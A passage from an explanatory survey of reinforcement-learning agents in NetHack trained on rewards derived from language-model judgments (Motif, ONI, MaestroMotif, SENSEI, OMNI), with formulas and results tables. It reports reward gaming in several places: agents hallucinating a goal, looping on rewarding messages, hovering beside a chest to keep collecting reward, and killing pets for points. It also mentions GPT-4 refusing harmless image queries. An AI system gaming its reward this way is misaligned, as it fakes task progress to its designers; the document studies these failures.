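L(φ) = −E[ 1[y = 1] · log P(o₁ ≻ o₂) + 1[y = 2] · log P(o₂ ≻ o₁) + 1[y = ∅] · log √(P(o₁ ≻ o₂) · P(o₂ ≻ o₁)) ]

Here y is the label, ∅ stands for "neither", and E is the average over all labelled pairs. The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so only one of the three terms counts for any pair.

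- **Label 1.** The loss is −log P(o₁ ≻ o₂), which is large if the network gave the preferred message the lower number. Training raises the number for the first message and lowers the number for the second.
- **Label 2.** The same happens in the opposite direction.
- **Neither.** The logarithm of the square root is the average of the other two logarithms. This term is smallest when both messages have the same number, so training pulls the two together.

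Suppose the network returns 1.5 for "The door opens." and 0.5 for "It's solid stone." The formula then gives a probability of 0.73 that the labeller prefers the door message. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the door message, 1.31 if it chose the stone message, and 0.81 if it chose neither. The loss for "neither" is lowest, at 0.69, when the network returns the same number for both messages.

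Although each label records only a preference and not its strength, the network learns to give a higher number to a message that wins almost every comparison than to one that wins most of them. It can also give a number to an unlabelled message if the wording resembles that of messages in the data.

The loss depends only on the difference between two numbers. Adding 10 to every number would not change the loss, so a positive number does not by itself mean that an event is good. Klissarov and colleagues therefore subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation before using the numbers as rewards. A normalised value of 1.2 means that a message's number was 1.2 standard deviations above the average.

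The messages at the top of the resulting scale mostly describe events that suit a beginner in a dungeon, such as opening a door, moving a boulder, going downstairs, finding a hidden passage or killing a newt. Many of these events make later discoveries likely. The agent gets its reward when the door opens, before it finds whatever lies behind it, which makes it easier to learn which action was useful. The top messages also include some noise, such as "It's a wall." and a report that a black naga hatchling has bitten the hero.

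### From a value to a payment

The agent does not receive the normalised value directly. Motif first applies a threshold and an *episodic count*, the number of times the same message has occurred in the current episode:

r_int(m) = 1[r(m) ≥ ε] · r(m) / N(m)³

In this formula, m is the message, r(m) is its normalised value, and ε is the median of the values in the data. N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode, including the present occurrence. The agent receives no reward for a message whose value is below the median. If the value is above the median, the agent receives all of it the first time the message appears in an episode and much less with each repetition.

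| Occurrence of a message worth 1.2 | Calculation | Reward paid |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 / 1³ | 1.2 |
| Second | 1.2 / 2³ | 0.15 |
| Third | 1.2 / 3³ | 0.044 |
| Tenth | 1.2 / 10³ | 0.0012 |

Dividing by N³ shrinks the rewards for a repeated message so quickly that their sum has a limit. The series 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … approaches 1.202, so a message with an initial reward of 1.2 can give at most about 1.44 in one episode, however often the agent triggers it. Dividing by N instead would give a total of about 9 after a thousand repetitions, and not dividing at all would give 1,200. In practice, dividing by N³ is close to ELLM's rule of rewarding each goal once per episode.

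The count applies to the exact text of a message. Killing a newt and killing a jackal produce different messages, so each gives its full reward the first time, as do finding three gold pieces and finding four. An agent can therefore keep getting reward by doing varied things. The counts return to zero when a new episode begins.

In the third phase, the agent trains on this reward with PPO while the reward model stays fixed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts one experiment in which adding the task reward led to an exploit where the agent hallucinated its goal instead of travelling to it.

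### What each choice costs

Klissarov and colleagues varied the exponent and the threshold on the score task and found that most settings worked about equally well. The exception was an exponent of zero, which removes the count. Llama 2 ranks messages about armour and weapons highly, which is sensible guidance for a human player, but the score task gives the agent no actions for using such objects. Without the count, the agent got stuck in endless loops, pursuing things it could not achieve.

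Zheng and colleagues saw a similar collapse in their NetHack version of ELLM, which rewards the agent when a message resembles a written goal. The method was competitive with the count, but without it the agent made no progress on any of the three tasks they tried. The count limits how much reward the agent can collect from the underlying mistake, but it does not correct that mistake, since the language model still has no information about what the agent can do.

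The threshold is meant to remove noise from an imperfect labeller, but it does so by discarding the lower half of the scale, where the bad events are. The least preferred messages include kicking the kitten, collapsing under a heavy load and feeling weak from hunger. If kicking the kitten has a value of −2 and a dull remark has a value just below the median, both give a reward of zero, and the agent never receives the labeller's distinction between harmful and dull events. It may still learn to avoid starving, because death ends the flow of rewards, but kicking the kitten has no such consequence.

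Neither device removes the labeller's bias toward longer messages, which Klissarov and colleagues noticed when they inspected the highest values. Part of that preference may be reasonable, since a longer message can report more events. But if two messages describe equally useful events, the longer one may receive a higher reward, which would give an agent an incentive to seek it out. The researchers warn that this may lower the quality of the reward.

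### Training the reward model on worse play

A reward model can learn only from the messages in its data, so the skill and variety of the play that produced the data could affect both the reward model and the agents trained with it. Klissarov and colleagues tested this by discarding labelled pairs according to the game score of the episodes they came from, then retraining the reward model and training new agents with both the intrinsic and the task reward.

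In one series of experiments, the researchers removed every pair that included an observation from an episode that scored above a limit of 1,300, 1,000, 700 or 400 points. Performance fell only slightly with limits down to 700 but collapsed at 400. In the other series, they reduced variety by cutting off both ends of the score distribution. Removing the lowest and highest 25 percent did little harm, but removing 35 percent at each end ruined performance.

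These filters also shrink the dataset, which makes the collapse hard to interpret. Both observations in a pair must pass the filter, so keeping the middle half of the distribution should leave about a quarter of the pairs, or 125,000. Keeping the middle 30 percent should leave about 9 percent, or 45,000. These estimates fit the reported sizes of around 100,000 pairs at the last successful setting and a few tens of thousands at the failures. The agents may have failed because the remaining play was too poor or too uniform, or because too few labels were left. A comparison with the same number of pairs at every filter level would separate these explanations.

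The result still suggests that a fifth of Motif's labels would have been nearly enough, which is useful to anyone short of computing time. It does not show that Motif would work without agents trained on the score, because even the weakest episodes came from such agents.

### ONI: labelling while the agent plays

Zheng and colleagues object mainly to that dependence. Before Motif can help with the staircase and oracle tasks, someone has to train other agents for a billion steps on the score, which provides frequent rewards. Many problems have no such second reward, and collecting varied data without one requires the exploration that the intrinsic reward is supposed to provide. Zheng and colleagues also object to the delay, since labelling can take days of GPU time and must finish before the other phases begin.

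Their system, ONI, carries out all three phases at once:

1. The agent plays 480 copies of NetHack in parallel.
2. ONI puts the captions it encounters in a queue and sends the newest ones to a language model on a separate machine.
3. The labels come back and go into a table.
4. The reward model, if there is one, trains on the growing table, while the agent trains on the rewards available at that moment.

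No part of the system waits for another, so if the language model falls behind, the agent keeps playing and uses the labels it already has. Until the first 25,000 labels arrive, the system updates the reward model only a few times with each new batch, to keep it from fitting too closely to a few examples.

This arrangement slows training only a little. On one A100 GPU with 48 processor cores, ordinary training runs at about 32,000 game steps per second. ONI runs at 30,000 when it only looks up labels and at 26,000 when it also trains a classifier. A run of 2 billion steps takes 19 to 20 hours.

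In that time, the language model labels about 810,000 captions, or roughly 0.04 percent of the observations. The labels cover a larger share of the game than that, because most NetHack screens have no message, the common messages recur constantly, and a stored label applies to every later occurrence of the same text.

ONI's labeller is also much smaller than Motif's. Zheng and colleagues reran Motif with the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and found no significant difference on the score and oracle tasks, so they used the smaller one.

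### A lookup table, a classifier and a ranking model

Zheng and colleagues built three versions of the reward. The simplest is a **lookup table**. The language model labels each caption as helpful (1) or unhelpful (0), and the table H stores the answer. For a caption c,

r_int = H(c) if c is in the table, and 0 otherwise.

This method needs no fitting or threshold, but the agent gets no reward for a helpful event until someone has labelled the event's exact wording.

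The **classifier** is a small network trained on the same labels to predict the probability that a caption is helpful. The reward is 1 if the probability is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A label for killing a newt can therefore help the classifier reward killing a jackal too. Like the lookup table, it gives the same reward for a few gold pieces as for a rare treasure.

The **ranking model** uses Motif's loss to learn graded values from a language model's judgments of which of two captions is better. Because its data keep changing, ONI cannot compute a mean, a standard deviation and a median in advance. Instead, it keeps a running mean and standard deviation and rewards only messages with values above the average.

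| | Lookup table | Classifier | Ranking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the language model | Is this message helpful? | Is this message helpful? | Which message is better? |
| Reward for a new wording | 0 | 1 or 0, as predicted | Predicted value, if above average |
| A little gold and a lot of gold | Same reward | Same reward | Rewards can differ |

All three versions divide the reward by the cube of the episodic count, as Motif does.

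The yes/no prompt gives the language model four worked examples. Three show helpful events: killing a goblin and gaining a level, hearing someone count money, and picking up five gold pieces. Like Motif's prompt, it also specifies play that maximises the score. ONI no longer needs the score to collect its data, but its prompt still directs the language model to favour events that raise the score.

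The classifier did slightly but consistently better than the lookup table in every task, and it matched Motif in all but the oracle task. The ranking model brought no significant gain over the classifier, even though it can express finer distinctions. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the tasks are too easy to reveal a difference. Their agents stay in the earliest part of NetHack, where the same few helpful messages recur, and they would expect the more general methods to outperform the simpler ones when captions are more varied.

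The classifier's cut-off made little difference either. Using the predicted probability as the reward worked about as well as using 1 or 0. Each caption keeps the first label it received, so the network never trains on conflicting labels for the same caption, and its predictions end up close to 0 or 1.

### How many labels, and which ones

To simulate having fewer labels, Zheng and colleagues randomly discarded most of them before they reached the lookup table, keeping 10 percent in one test and 1 percent in another. At 1 percent, which would be about 8,100 of 810,000 captions, the lookup table's performance dropped sharply, while the classifier performed comparably to the version with all the labels. This is because the agent earns nothing from the lookup table for a caption whose label was discarded, whereas the classifier can often infer the missing label from similar captions.

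Using four GPUs for the language model instead of one produced many more labels but had no significant effect on the agents' performance on the score and oracle tasks. Many of the labels were probably redundant. A few thousand labels can be enough for a classifier that gives a yes/no reward, so a shortage of labels alone is a less obvious explanation for Motif's collapse with filtered data, though comparisons may need more data than yes/no answers do.

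Whether the agent learned from the ranking model depended on the choice of captions. Motif draws its pairs from the messages as they occurred, including duplicates. When Zheng and colleagues instead stored each distinct caption only once, the list stopped growing at about 70,000 captions and the agent failed to learn.

Their explanation is that, without duplicates, the reward model never learns a reliable value for the blank message. The agent sees this message far more often than any other, so an error in its value affects training constantly. In the list without duplicates, it is one entry among 70,000 and appears in only about one pair in 35,000, so the language model mostly compares rare messages. With duplicates left in, frequent captions are compared often. The classifier stores each caption once but does not have this problem, perhaps because one yes/no answer settles a caption's reward,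 whereas a ranking needs many comparisons to place it.

### One reward for each skill

Motif and ONI each rank events on a single scale for the whole game. In *MaestroMotif*, Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024) instead fitted a separate reward for each of five skills. One skill explores a dungeon level, two look for stairs down or up, one trades with shopkeepers, and one uses altars to check whether items are cursed. A person describes each skill, and Llama 3.1 70B uses the description to compare observations.

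Messages alone gave the labeller too little context for such specific judgments. The message "You see here a whistle." does not show whether the agent is making progress toward the stairs. The researchers added the hero's dungeon level and experience level to the text, along with a summary of what had changed over the last 100 steps, so that the labeller could judge a short stretch of play as well as a single moment.

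Even with these rewards, most skills failed to improve when the agent practised each one in separate episodes, because an agent that can't survive or find its way around seldom meets a shopkeeper. MaestroMotif therefore switches between skills within an episode, following rules that a language model has written as code. The simpler skills improve first and let the agent reach places where it can practise the harder ones.

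The combined system entered the Gnomish Mines, a side branch of the dungeon, in 46 percent of episodes, compared with 9 percent for a Motif agent trained to do so. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the richer descriptions, because the written rules also contributed to it.

### Comparing images instead of messages

Most environments do not print messages, so *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4 to compare pairs of images and say which is more interesting. The system was tested in MiniHack, a set of small tasks built from NetHack, and in Robodesk, a simulated robot arm at a desk. The first images came from an agent that explored out of curiosity alone, for 500,000 steps in MiniHack and a million in Robodesk. Because SENSEI needs no task reward to collect this data, it avoids Motif's dependence on the score, as ONI does, but it still labels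 everything in advance.

Using images introduced new kinds of labelling error. GPT-4 sometimes mistook the staircase at the entrance for the exit, so the researchers drew ordinary floor over the staircase. GPT-4 also refused some queries, apparently because the hero's horned helmet looked demonic, so they replaced the hero with a tourist in a Hawaiian shirt. In Robodesk, the arm often hid the objects, so the researchers asked about each pair twice, using two camera angles. They kept only the pairs with matching answers, which were about 70 percent of the 200,000 pairs.

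SENSEI cannot use an episodic count, because images rarely repeat exactly. It adds a bonus for uncertainty:

r = r_sem + β · r_dis

The first part, r_sem, is the value learned from GPT-4's comparisons. The second, r_dis, measures how much a group of networks differ in their predictions of what will happen next, and it shrinks as the networks learn. The weight β is larger when the agent is already somewhere interesting, so the agent first heads for a promising place, such as a key, and then tries unfamiliar actions there.

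An experiment without the bonus shows why a reward for interesting states needs something like it. In one MiniHack task, the agent had to take a key to a chest and open it. It often reached the chest with the key but then hovered beside it, because it received a high reward at every step there and opening the chest would have ended the episode. An agent that arrives at step 300 of an 800-step episode would give up 500 more steps of reward by opening the chest. Motif's loops without the count have the same cause, since any state that keeps giving reward can hold the agent in place.

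Sancaktar and colleagues found that SENSEI partly reinforces whatever behaviour is common in the first round of exploration, and that it starts faster with richer initial data. They suggest another round of labelling with images from the improved agent. Their supplementary page, *sensei icml rebuttal*, gives an example from a Pokémon game in which the reward from a second round falls as poison takes effect during a battle and rises sharply after a trainer is defeated.

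### When the labeller does not know the task

All of these systems assume that some events are better than others for almost any purpose. This assumption is fairly safe in NetHack. Klissarov and colleagues removed the sentence about score, monsters, gold and stairs from Motif's prompt, and the resulting reward still produced good agents, because Llama 2 could identify progress in such a famous game without it.

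In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) used Motif as a baseline in a setting where the assumption fails. One of their environments was BabyAI, a grid world in which the agent receives a written mission, such as picking up a grey key. They hid the mission from the labeller, DeepSeek-R1 70B, and had it compare 5,000 pairs of short descriptions that included the agent's actions. The reward model then predicted the labels on held-out pairs with 50.2 percent accuracy, no better than chance.

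In 78.8 percent of its answers, the labeller made up a mission, referring to a goal or task that was not in the prompt. In one pair, the surroundings were identical, but one agent did nothing and the other tried to pick up the object in front of it. The labeller rated the agent that did nothing higher, and its explanation was that picking things up is unnecessary when the task is to go somewhere. That label would have been wrong if the mission had been to fetch a key.

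Dai and colleagues used a hundredth as many pairs as Motif, which makes their test a hard one, but more labels of the same kind would still have lacked the mission. The only signal they found that did not depend on the mission was bumping into walls, which happened too rarely to guide training. They contrast this with Crafter, where losing health or crafting a tool is informative whatever the task. They mistakenly say that Motif was first tested on Crafter rather than NetHack, but the contrast holds for NetHack too. A labeller can judge the value of a message such as "You descend the stairs." without further instructions, but needs to know the goal to judge a left turn in a grid world.

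## What agents trained on these comparisons achieved in NetHack

Klissarov and colleagues tested Motif on five tasks, which were raising the game score, finding the Oracle, and reaching the staircases to the second, third and fourth dungeon levels. Each agent trained for 2 billion steps, and the results are averages over ten random seeds. The agents in the main comparison had the same neural network and learning algorithm, but received either the task reward alone or the task reward plus the RND novelty bonus. The researchers tried six weights for that bonus and kept the best one, so a badly chosen weight is unlikely to explain RND's results.

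### The score task

An agent trained only on Motif's intrinsic reward reached a higher score than an agent trained on the score itself. Combining the two rewards raised the score further and sped up learning, while adding RND to the score brought almost no benefit. Klissarov and colleagues published these results as learning curves, without a table of final scores. They also note that agents trained with Motif sometimes performed twice as well as the agents that had supplied its data.

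The score-trained agent must have remained far from the highest-scoring policy, since the agent trained on the comparisons outscored it. Its reward measured the score exactly, but following that reward step by step led it into a style of play that limited its score.

The game score also helped Motif's agent indirectly, through the labelling prompt and the agents that supplied the messages. Agents trained only on the intrinsic reward did well on the score task without the prompt's hints about score, monsters, gold and stairs, and significantly better with them. The researchers call the version without hints a zero-knowledge prompt, although it still names NetHack and asks Llama 2 to state the goal of the game.

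### The staircases and the Oracle

On the other four tasks, the agent gets no task reward until it reaches its destination.

| Task | Task reward alone | Task reward and RND | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase to level 2 | Slower than Motif | Highest final success rate | Learned fastest, but ended below RND |
| Staircase to level 3 | 0% | 0% | Clear progress, and more with both rewards |
| Staircase to level 4 | 0% | 0% | Clear progress, and more with both rewards |
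| Oracle | No meaningful progress | No meaningful progress | About 30% with both rewards, mostly by hallucinating the Oracle |

RND probably did well on the easiest task because an agent that keeps visiting new places on the first level will eventually find the stairs. To reach the third or fourth level, the agent has to find several staircases in a row and survive the monsters on the way. It gets no task reward for partial progress, and a novelty bonus does little to help it learn to fight.

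For the runs without task reward on the two deeper staircases, the researchers let each episode continue until the hero died, according to their code page. With the task reward, an episode ended as soon as the agent reached the goal. If the runs without task reward had ended there too, reaching the staircase would have cut off all further intrinsic reward, giving the agent a reason to stay away from it. SENSEI's agent hovered beside the chest for the same reason. The agents with and without task reward therefore played under slightly different rules.

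The zeros in the table make the competing methods look slightly weaker than they are. In an appendix, Klissarov and colleagues compare Motif with more methods, including two newer novelty bonuses, E3B and NovelD. Some of these methods made gains on the level-4 staircase when they also received the task reward, though none was competitive with Motif. Zheng and colleagues later left novelty bonuses out of their experiments, saying that such bonuses had not improved on the task reward in these tasks, a claim slightly stronger than the appendix supports.

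### ONI's results without a prepared dataset

Zheng and colleagues trained their ONI agents for 2 billion steps with five seeds per method. The tasks were to increase the score, find the Oracle and reach the two deeper staircases.

An agent trained with only the task reward did reasonably well on the score but failed completely on the other three tasks, where all three versions of ONI did significantly better. The yes/no classifier matched Motif on both staircase tasks using only messages from the agent's own play, so Motif's gains there do not depend on messages from score-trained agents. The gains may still depend partly on the prompt, which favours a high score in both systems.

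Zheng and colleagues then removed the task reward and measured the hero's experience level, the depth reached in the dungeon, the gold collected and the number of different locations visited. All three versions made progress on all four measures. The ranking model produced the highest experience levels, while the classifier did best on the other three.

This difference may arise because the ranking model can give a larger reward for killing a monster or gaining a level than for finding a few coins. The classifier gives equal rewards, so an agent may get as much reward from wandering around and picking things up as from fighting. Zheng and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their result shows that agents trained with different rewards can perform equally well on a task and still play differently.

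### Why rewarding an open door helps

Klissarov and colleagues attribute much of Motif's success to what they call *anticipatory rewards*, which the agent receives for events that tend to come before progress. A typical example is the game message "The door opens."

Suppose a staircase lies 300 steps beyond a closed door. With only the task reward, the agent receives nothing until it reaches the staircase, and the learning algorithm must determine which earlier actions mattered. This is the problem of *credit assignment*. Most of the 300 actions made little difference, but the algorithm can determine this only by comparing many successful and unsuccessful episodes. A novelty bonus helps somewhat, because the agent receives it on seeing the new room. Motif rewards the agent immediately after the action that opens the door.

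This makes the reward resemble a *value function*, which estimates the return an agent can expect from its current state. Reinforcement learning algorithms normally learn these estimates from experience. An agent that has often found stairs behind doors will expect a higher return when a door opens, and that expectation helps it learn which actions were good. Llama 2's preferences provide a rough estimate before the agent has found any stairs. Klissarov and colleagues point out that people who train agents by hand also tend to give rewards in anticipation of progress.

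A value function depends on what the agent can do, and its estimate changes as the agent learns, but Motif's reward model stays fixed. It gives "The door opens." the same value for a skilled fighter as for a hero who will die in the next room, and the agent receives that reward whether or not it goes through the door. When the researchers asked Llama 2 to favour gold, the messages that rose in the ranking included "The door resists!", which NetHack prints when an attempt to open a stuck door fails. An agent can earn this reward without getting any closer to gold.

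The main evidence for this account is that many of the messages with the highest values describe exploration. Klissarov and colleagues say only that anticipation may explain Motif's performance. A more direct test would check whether messages with higher rewards are followed by more progress. *AI Finds A Way* reports another of their conjectures, that Motif's reward made the agent better at exploring and so led it to encounter rarer parts of the game.

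### How the agents played

The score-trained agent descended quickly. Each new level raised its score and offered more gold, but deeper levels have stronger monsters, and its character arrived with too little experience to fight them. An agent that dies early loses the points it could have earned later.

The agent trained only on Motif's reward stayed alive longer, killed more monsters and gained more experience levels. Klissarov and colleagues consider this closer to how people play. The agent trained on both rewards first became a better fighter and then went deeper into the dungeon. It died sooner than the agent with only Motif's reward but collected more gold and scored higher. This fits the explanation for the paradox on the score task, since survival skills raise the score only after a delay, and Motif rewards many of the small steps toward acquiring them.

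The hero starts the game with a kitten or a little dog that can fight monsters and pick up objects. Killing the pet earns points and stops it from killing monsters that the hero could have killed for points. Most people would not kill it unless the game forced them to.

| Reward during training | How often the agent killed its pet |
|---|---|
| Game score | 99.4% ± 0.63 |
| Motif's intrinsic reward | 33.4% ± 25.14 |

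Nearly all the score-trained agents had learned to kill their pets for points. The Motif agents did so far less often, but the large spread in their results suggests that some training runs produced agents that killed their pets much more often than others. Their average of one third is still high for behaviour that people avoid.

Motif's threshold may account for some of these deaths. It sets the low values of messages about harming a pet to zero, so Motif removes the score's incentive to attack the pet but doesn't penalize the attack. A version of Motif that kept the negative values could show whether a penalty would protect the pet.

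### Steering an agent through the prompt

Changing Motif's prompt changes the labels, which changes the reward and the agent trained on it. Klissarov and colleagues added three instructions to the zero-knowledge prompt, one at a time, and had Llama 2 relabel the same 500,000 pairs for each one. They then trained five agents on each resulting reward and compared them with agents trained on the reward from the unmodified prompt.

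| Agent | What the instruction favours | Change in the target behaviour | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Gold Collector | Collecting gold | +106% gold | 64% to 157% |
| The Descender | Going down the dungeon | +17% descents | 9% to 26% |
| The Monster Slayer | Fighting | +150% kills | 140% to 161% |

All three intervals exclude zero, so each instruction affected its target. The Descender improved least, perhaps because Llama 2 already treats going deeper as the aim of NetHack without such an instruction.

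The instructions also told Llama 2 what never to prefer, such as play that collected gold when labelling for the Monster Slayer, or play that involved combat when labelling for the Gold Collector. The published figures cover only the behaviour that each instruction was meant to increase. The prohibitions probably had a weaker effect, because a message that Llama 2 never prefers falls to the bottom of the scale and earns zero, so the agent loses time on a prohibited act but no reward.

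To see what each instruction had changed, the researchers listed the messages that rose furthest in the ranking compared with the unmodified prompt. The Gold Collector's list includes messages about finding a few gold pieces and hearing someone count money. The Descender's list includes messages about recovering from blindness and finding a hidden door, which help the agent get around, but also "You are lucky! Full moon tonight." NetHack takes the phase of the moon from the computer's calendar. Errors like this do little harm because the agent cannot make the message appear.

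A more serious problem is that the Monster Slayer's list contains "Really attack the little dog?", the question that appears before the hero strikes a pet. With the default prompt, a similar question about attacking another peaceful character had been among the least preferred messages. The new instruction called for combat without excepting friendly animals, and Llama 2's labels followed it literally. Messages about missing a newt and being bitten by a jackal also rose, although they show only that the hero is fighting, not that the fight is going well.

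The agents killed many more monsters, so rewarding any sign of combat was good enough for that purpose. Klissarov and colleagues reported pet deaths for the score-trained agent and the ordinary Motif agent, but not for the Monster Slayer. Their finding about the little dog therefore shows what the reward favoured, but not how often the Monster Slayer acted on it.

Zheng and colleagues adapted the gold and combat instructions for ONI's yes/no prompt. They also had to relabel the prompt's worked examples, since killing a goblin and gaining a level helps an agent seeking a high score but not one that should only collect gold. A prompt with examples therefore takes more care to adapt to a new goal than a single sentence of instructions.

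### Whether a larger language model helps

Klissarov and colleagues compared labels from the versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. On the staircase to level 3, agents with both rewards succeeded more often as the labelling model grew. Agents trained on the largest model's labels also completed the oracle task much more consistently than those trained on labels from the other two. The improvement took fairly little compute. On their code page, the researchers estimate 32 GPU hours per 100,000 pairs for the smallest model, 40 for the middle one and 72 for the largest.

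By contrast, Zheng and colleagues reran Motif on the score and oracle tasks with five seeds and found no significant difference between the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

Both findings could be correct if knowledge beyond a certain level does little to improve the labels. The messages are short, and most come from the beginning of the game. The labeller has to make judgments such as preferring killing a newt to bumping into a wall. If Llama 2 7B often gets such comparisons wrong, a larger model will improve the reward, but if Llama 3.1 8B already gets nearly all of them right, the 70B version can improve it only slightly. Parameter counts are also a poor guide across generations, because a newer small model may have learned more about NetHack than an older one of similar size.

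Differences between the experiments may explain part of the disagreement. Zheng and colleagues did not repeat the size comparison on the level-3 staircase, where the Llama 2 results improved steadily. Both groups used the oracle task, but it is a fragile measure of a labeller's quality, because rewording the prompt alone changed how the agents solved it. With only five seeds, a moderate difference could also go unnoticed.

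Training agents on the level-3 staircase with labels from both Llama generations would help settle the question. If the two Llama 3.1 models performed alike there and Llama 2 7B still did worse, a knowledge threshold would be the better explanation. That threshold might be higher in harder parts of the game, since judging whether to use a rare magical item takes more knowledge than judging whether to open a door.

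### MaestroMotif: combining separately trained skills

A single reward is awkward for a task with several parts, because the player needs to do different things at different times. For example, the player may have to visit one branch of the dungeon, eat there and then go to another branch. MaestroMotif, the five-skill system that Klissarov and colleagues built after Motif, handles such tasks by having a language model write a program that selects which skill to use.

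Each skill consists of a policy, a rule for when it may start and a rule for when it must stop. The policies train only on rewards from language model comparisons, without the score or any other task reward. Once they have finished training, the system carries out a new task as follows:

1. A person describes the task and usually a strategy for it.
2. Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, writes a program that chooses a skill from information such as the dungeon level.
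3. The model also writes a test that simulates the program's choices. If the simulated sequence doesn't fit the strategy, it revises the program, up to three times.
4. During the game, the program selects a skill. The skill's policy chooses the actions until its stopping rule applies, and the program then selects again.

The agent needs no further training for the new task. Writing the program costs a few cents, while training a Motif agent for one task takes several days of GPU time.

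The skill rewards are more selective than Motif's. Motif rewards the upper half of the scale, while four of the skills reward only the top 15 percent and the exploring skill only the top 5 percent. The count of repeated events also covers only the last 20 steps instead of the whole episode. This makes the method easier to use in games where exact counting is difficult, but the agent can earn the full reward for an event again after a short wait, so the total reward from repeating it no longer has a low limit.

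Every skill's prompt includes an instruction for the labeller to reject anything that angers the hero's god, and the trading skill's prompt also includes a warning against stealing from shops.

#### Results on single tasks

Klissarov and colleagues tested MaestroMotif on tasks that involved reaching places and dealing with shopkeepers and altars. They averaged the results over nine runs, which combined three repetitions of skill training with three of program writing. For comparison, they trained a separate Motif agent for each task, trained another agent on the task reward plus the game score, and had a Llama model choose every action. The last three rows of the table give average numbers of events or items.

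| Task | MaestroMotif | Motif | Task reward and score | Llama choosing actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Reach Delphi, the Oracle's level | 29% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Reach Minetown, deeper in the Mines | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Transactions with shopkeepers | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Items identified by price | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Items checked for curses | 1.60 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

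A fifth method, much like ELLM, rewarded agents for the similarity between the task description and what happened in the game. It reached the Mines in 3 percent of episodes and failed at the other tasks. Llama's failure when it played the game directly supports the original reasoning behind Motif, since Llama models gave useful judgments about events but could not turn their knowledge into a workable sequence of key presses.

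The Delphi result is easier to interpret than Motif's 30 percent on the oracle task, because the Delphi task requires the agent to reach the right level of the dungeon rather than see something that looks like the Oracle.

#### Results on tasks with several parts

The researchers also set three longer tasks. The first required the agent to move among the first three levels until it had collected 20 gold pieces and defeated 25 monsters, and then try to quit the game. MaestroMotif succeeded in 24.8 percent of episodes. The second required it to reach experience level 4 before leaving the first dungeon level, sell an item and survive another 300 steps, and MaestroMotif succeeded in 7.1 percent of episodes. The third required it to find the Gnomish Mines, get hungry and eat there, and then travel to Delphi, and MaestroMotif succeeded in 7.9 percent of episodes. Motif, the similarity reward and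 Llama as a player scored zero on all three tasks.

These tasks favour a program because it can remember that the hero has already eaten or count dead monsters. MaestroMotif also received a good deal of human guidance. The prompt for the third task described how the Mines connect to the main dungeon, specified which skill would find food, and included an instruction for the program to head straight for Delphi afterwards. The agent needed no new training, but someone who knew NetHack had already worked out the plan.

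#### Where the improvement came from

Giving the other methods the same information did not help them. With all of MaestroMotif's guidance in its prompt, Motif still reached the Mines in 9 percent of episodes and Delphi in 1.7 percent. Llama as a player reached them in 0.3 percent. A single reward model seems unable to use instructions about the order of tasks, because it scores each event the same way throughout the game.

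The extra text in the skill labels also mattered. Removing the hero's dungeon level and experience level from what the labeller read cut overall performance to almost 30 percent of its normal level. Keeping these numbers but not showing how they had recently changed caused a similar loss. Adding recorded human games to the data also helped, since people do things that trained agents seldom do.

Sharing one neural network among the skills worked much better than giving each skill its own output layer. The researchers suspect that the separate output layers interfered with one another because some skills are used much more often than others. The exploring skill is active almost 50 times as often as the one that uses altars.

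Larger Llama models wrote better programs, and only the 405-billion-parameter model improved significantly from testing and revising its code. Larger models are therefore better at planning a long task in code, even though an 8-billion-parameter model may be large enough to judge short messages in the same game.

MaestroMotif can only do what some combination of its skills allows. A task that requires casting spells in a particular order would probably need a new skill, with its own description, labels and training. The designer therefore has to anticipate the kinds of task the system will face.

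#### High scores without much progress

Klissarov and colleagues also tested agents that maximise the game score on the places and interactions in the table. These agents scored highly but seldom reached the places or used the shops and altars, even when they had learned by imitating an expert. An agent can build up a high score by staying near the entrance and killing weak monsters.

This weakens the score as evidence that Motif's agents play well, and gives more weight to their success on the deeper staircases. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) trains language model agents on the NetHack score and reports it, but relies mainly on the progress measure from *BALROG* to judge how far the agents get in the game.

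## Choosing what to practise by what a language model finds interesting

ELLM, Motif and ONI turn a language model's judgments into reward for events in the game. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) instead uses such judgments to choose which task the agent practises next. At the start of an episode, the agent receives the name of a task, such as "collect wood". It earns a reward only if a separate test in code confirms that it completed the task. A bad choice of task can therefore waste time, but it cannot cause the agent to be rewarded for something it did not achieve.

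A large game offers far more tasks than an agent can practise, and many are too hard for a beginner or too easy to teach it anything. An established way to avoid both kinds is to favour tasks with high *learning progress*, the recent change in the agent's success rate on a task. But an agent can make steady progress on tasks that hardly matter. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that keeps rearranging silverware in slightly different ways. Each arrangement is new and learnable, so rewarding novelty or learning progress won't discourage this behaviour.

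Earlier researchers wrote formulas for novelty or diversity, and their systems scored well by producing trivial variations. Zhang and colleagues instead ask a language model which tasks people would find worthwhile and new, given what the agent can already do. They call this a *model of interestingness*. They reason that people often write about what interests or bores them, so a model trained on that writing should reflect the difference.

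### From success rates to practice time

OMNI regularly recalculates how likely the agent is to practise each task:

1. It tests the agent on every task and corrects for luck. If the agent succeeds at a rate s and a random player at a rate s₀, the corrected rate is p = (s − s₀) / (1 − s₀).
2. It keeps two moving averages. The first, p_recent, moves a tenth of the way toward each new result. The second, p_gradual, moves a tenth of the way toward p_recent and so lags behind it.
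3. It calculates learning progress as |f(p_recent) − f(p_gradual)|, where f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p)).
4. It turns learning progress into a weight between 0 and 1, by subtracting the mean over all tasks, dividing by the standard deviation and applying an S-shaped function called a sigmoid.
5. The language model labels tasks as interesting or boring, and OMNI multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001.
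6. It divides every weight by the total, so that the weights become probabilities.

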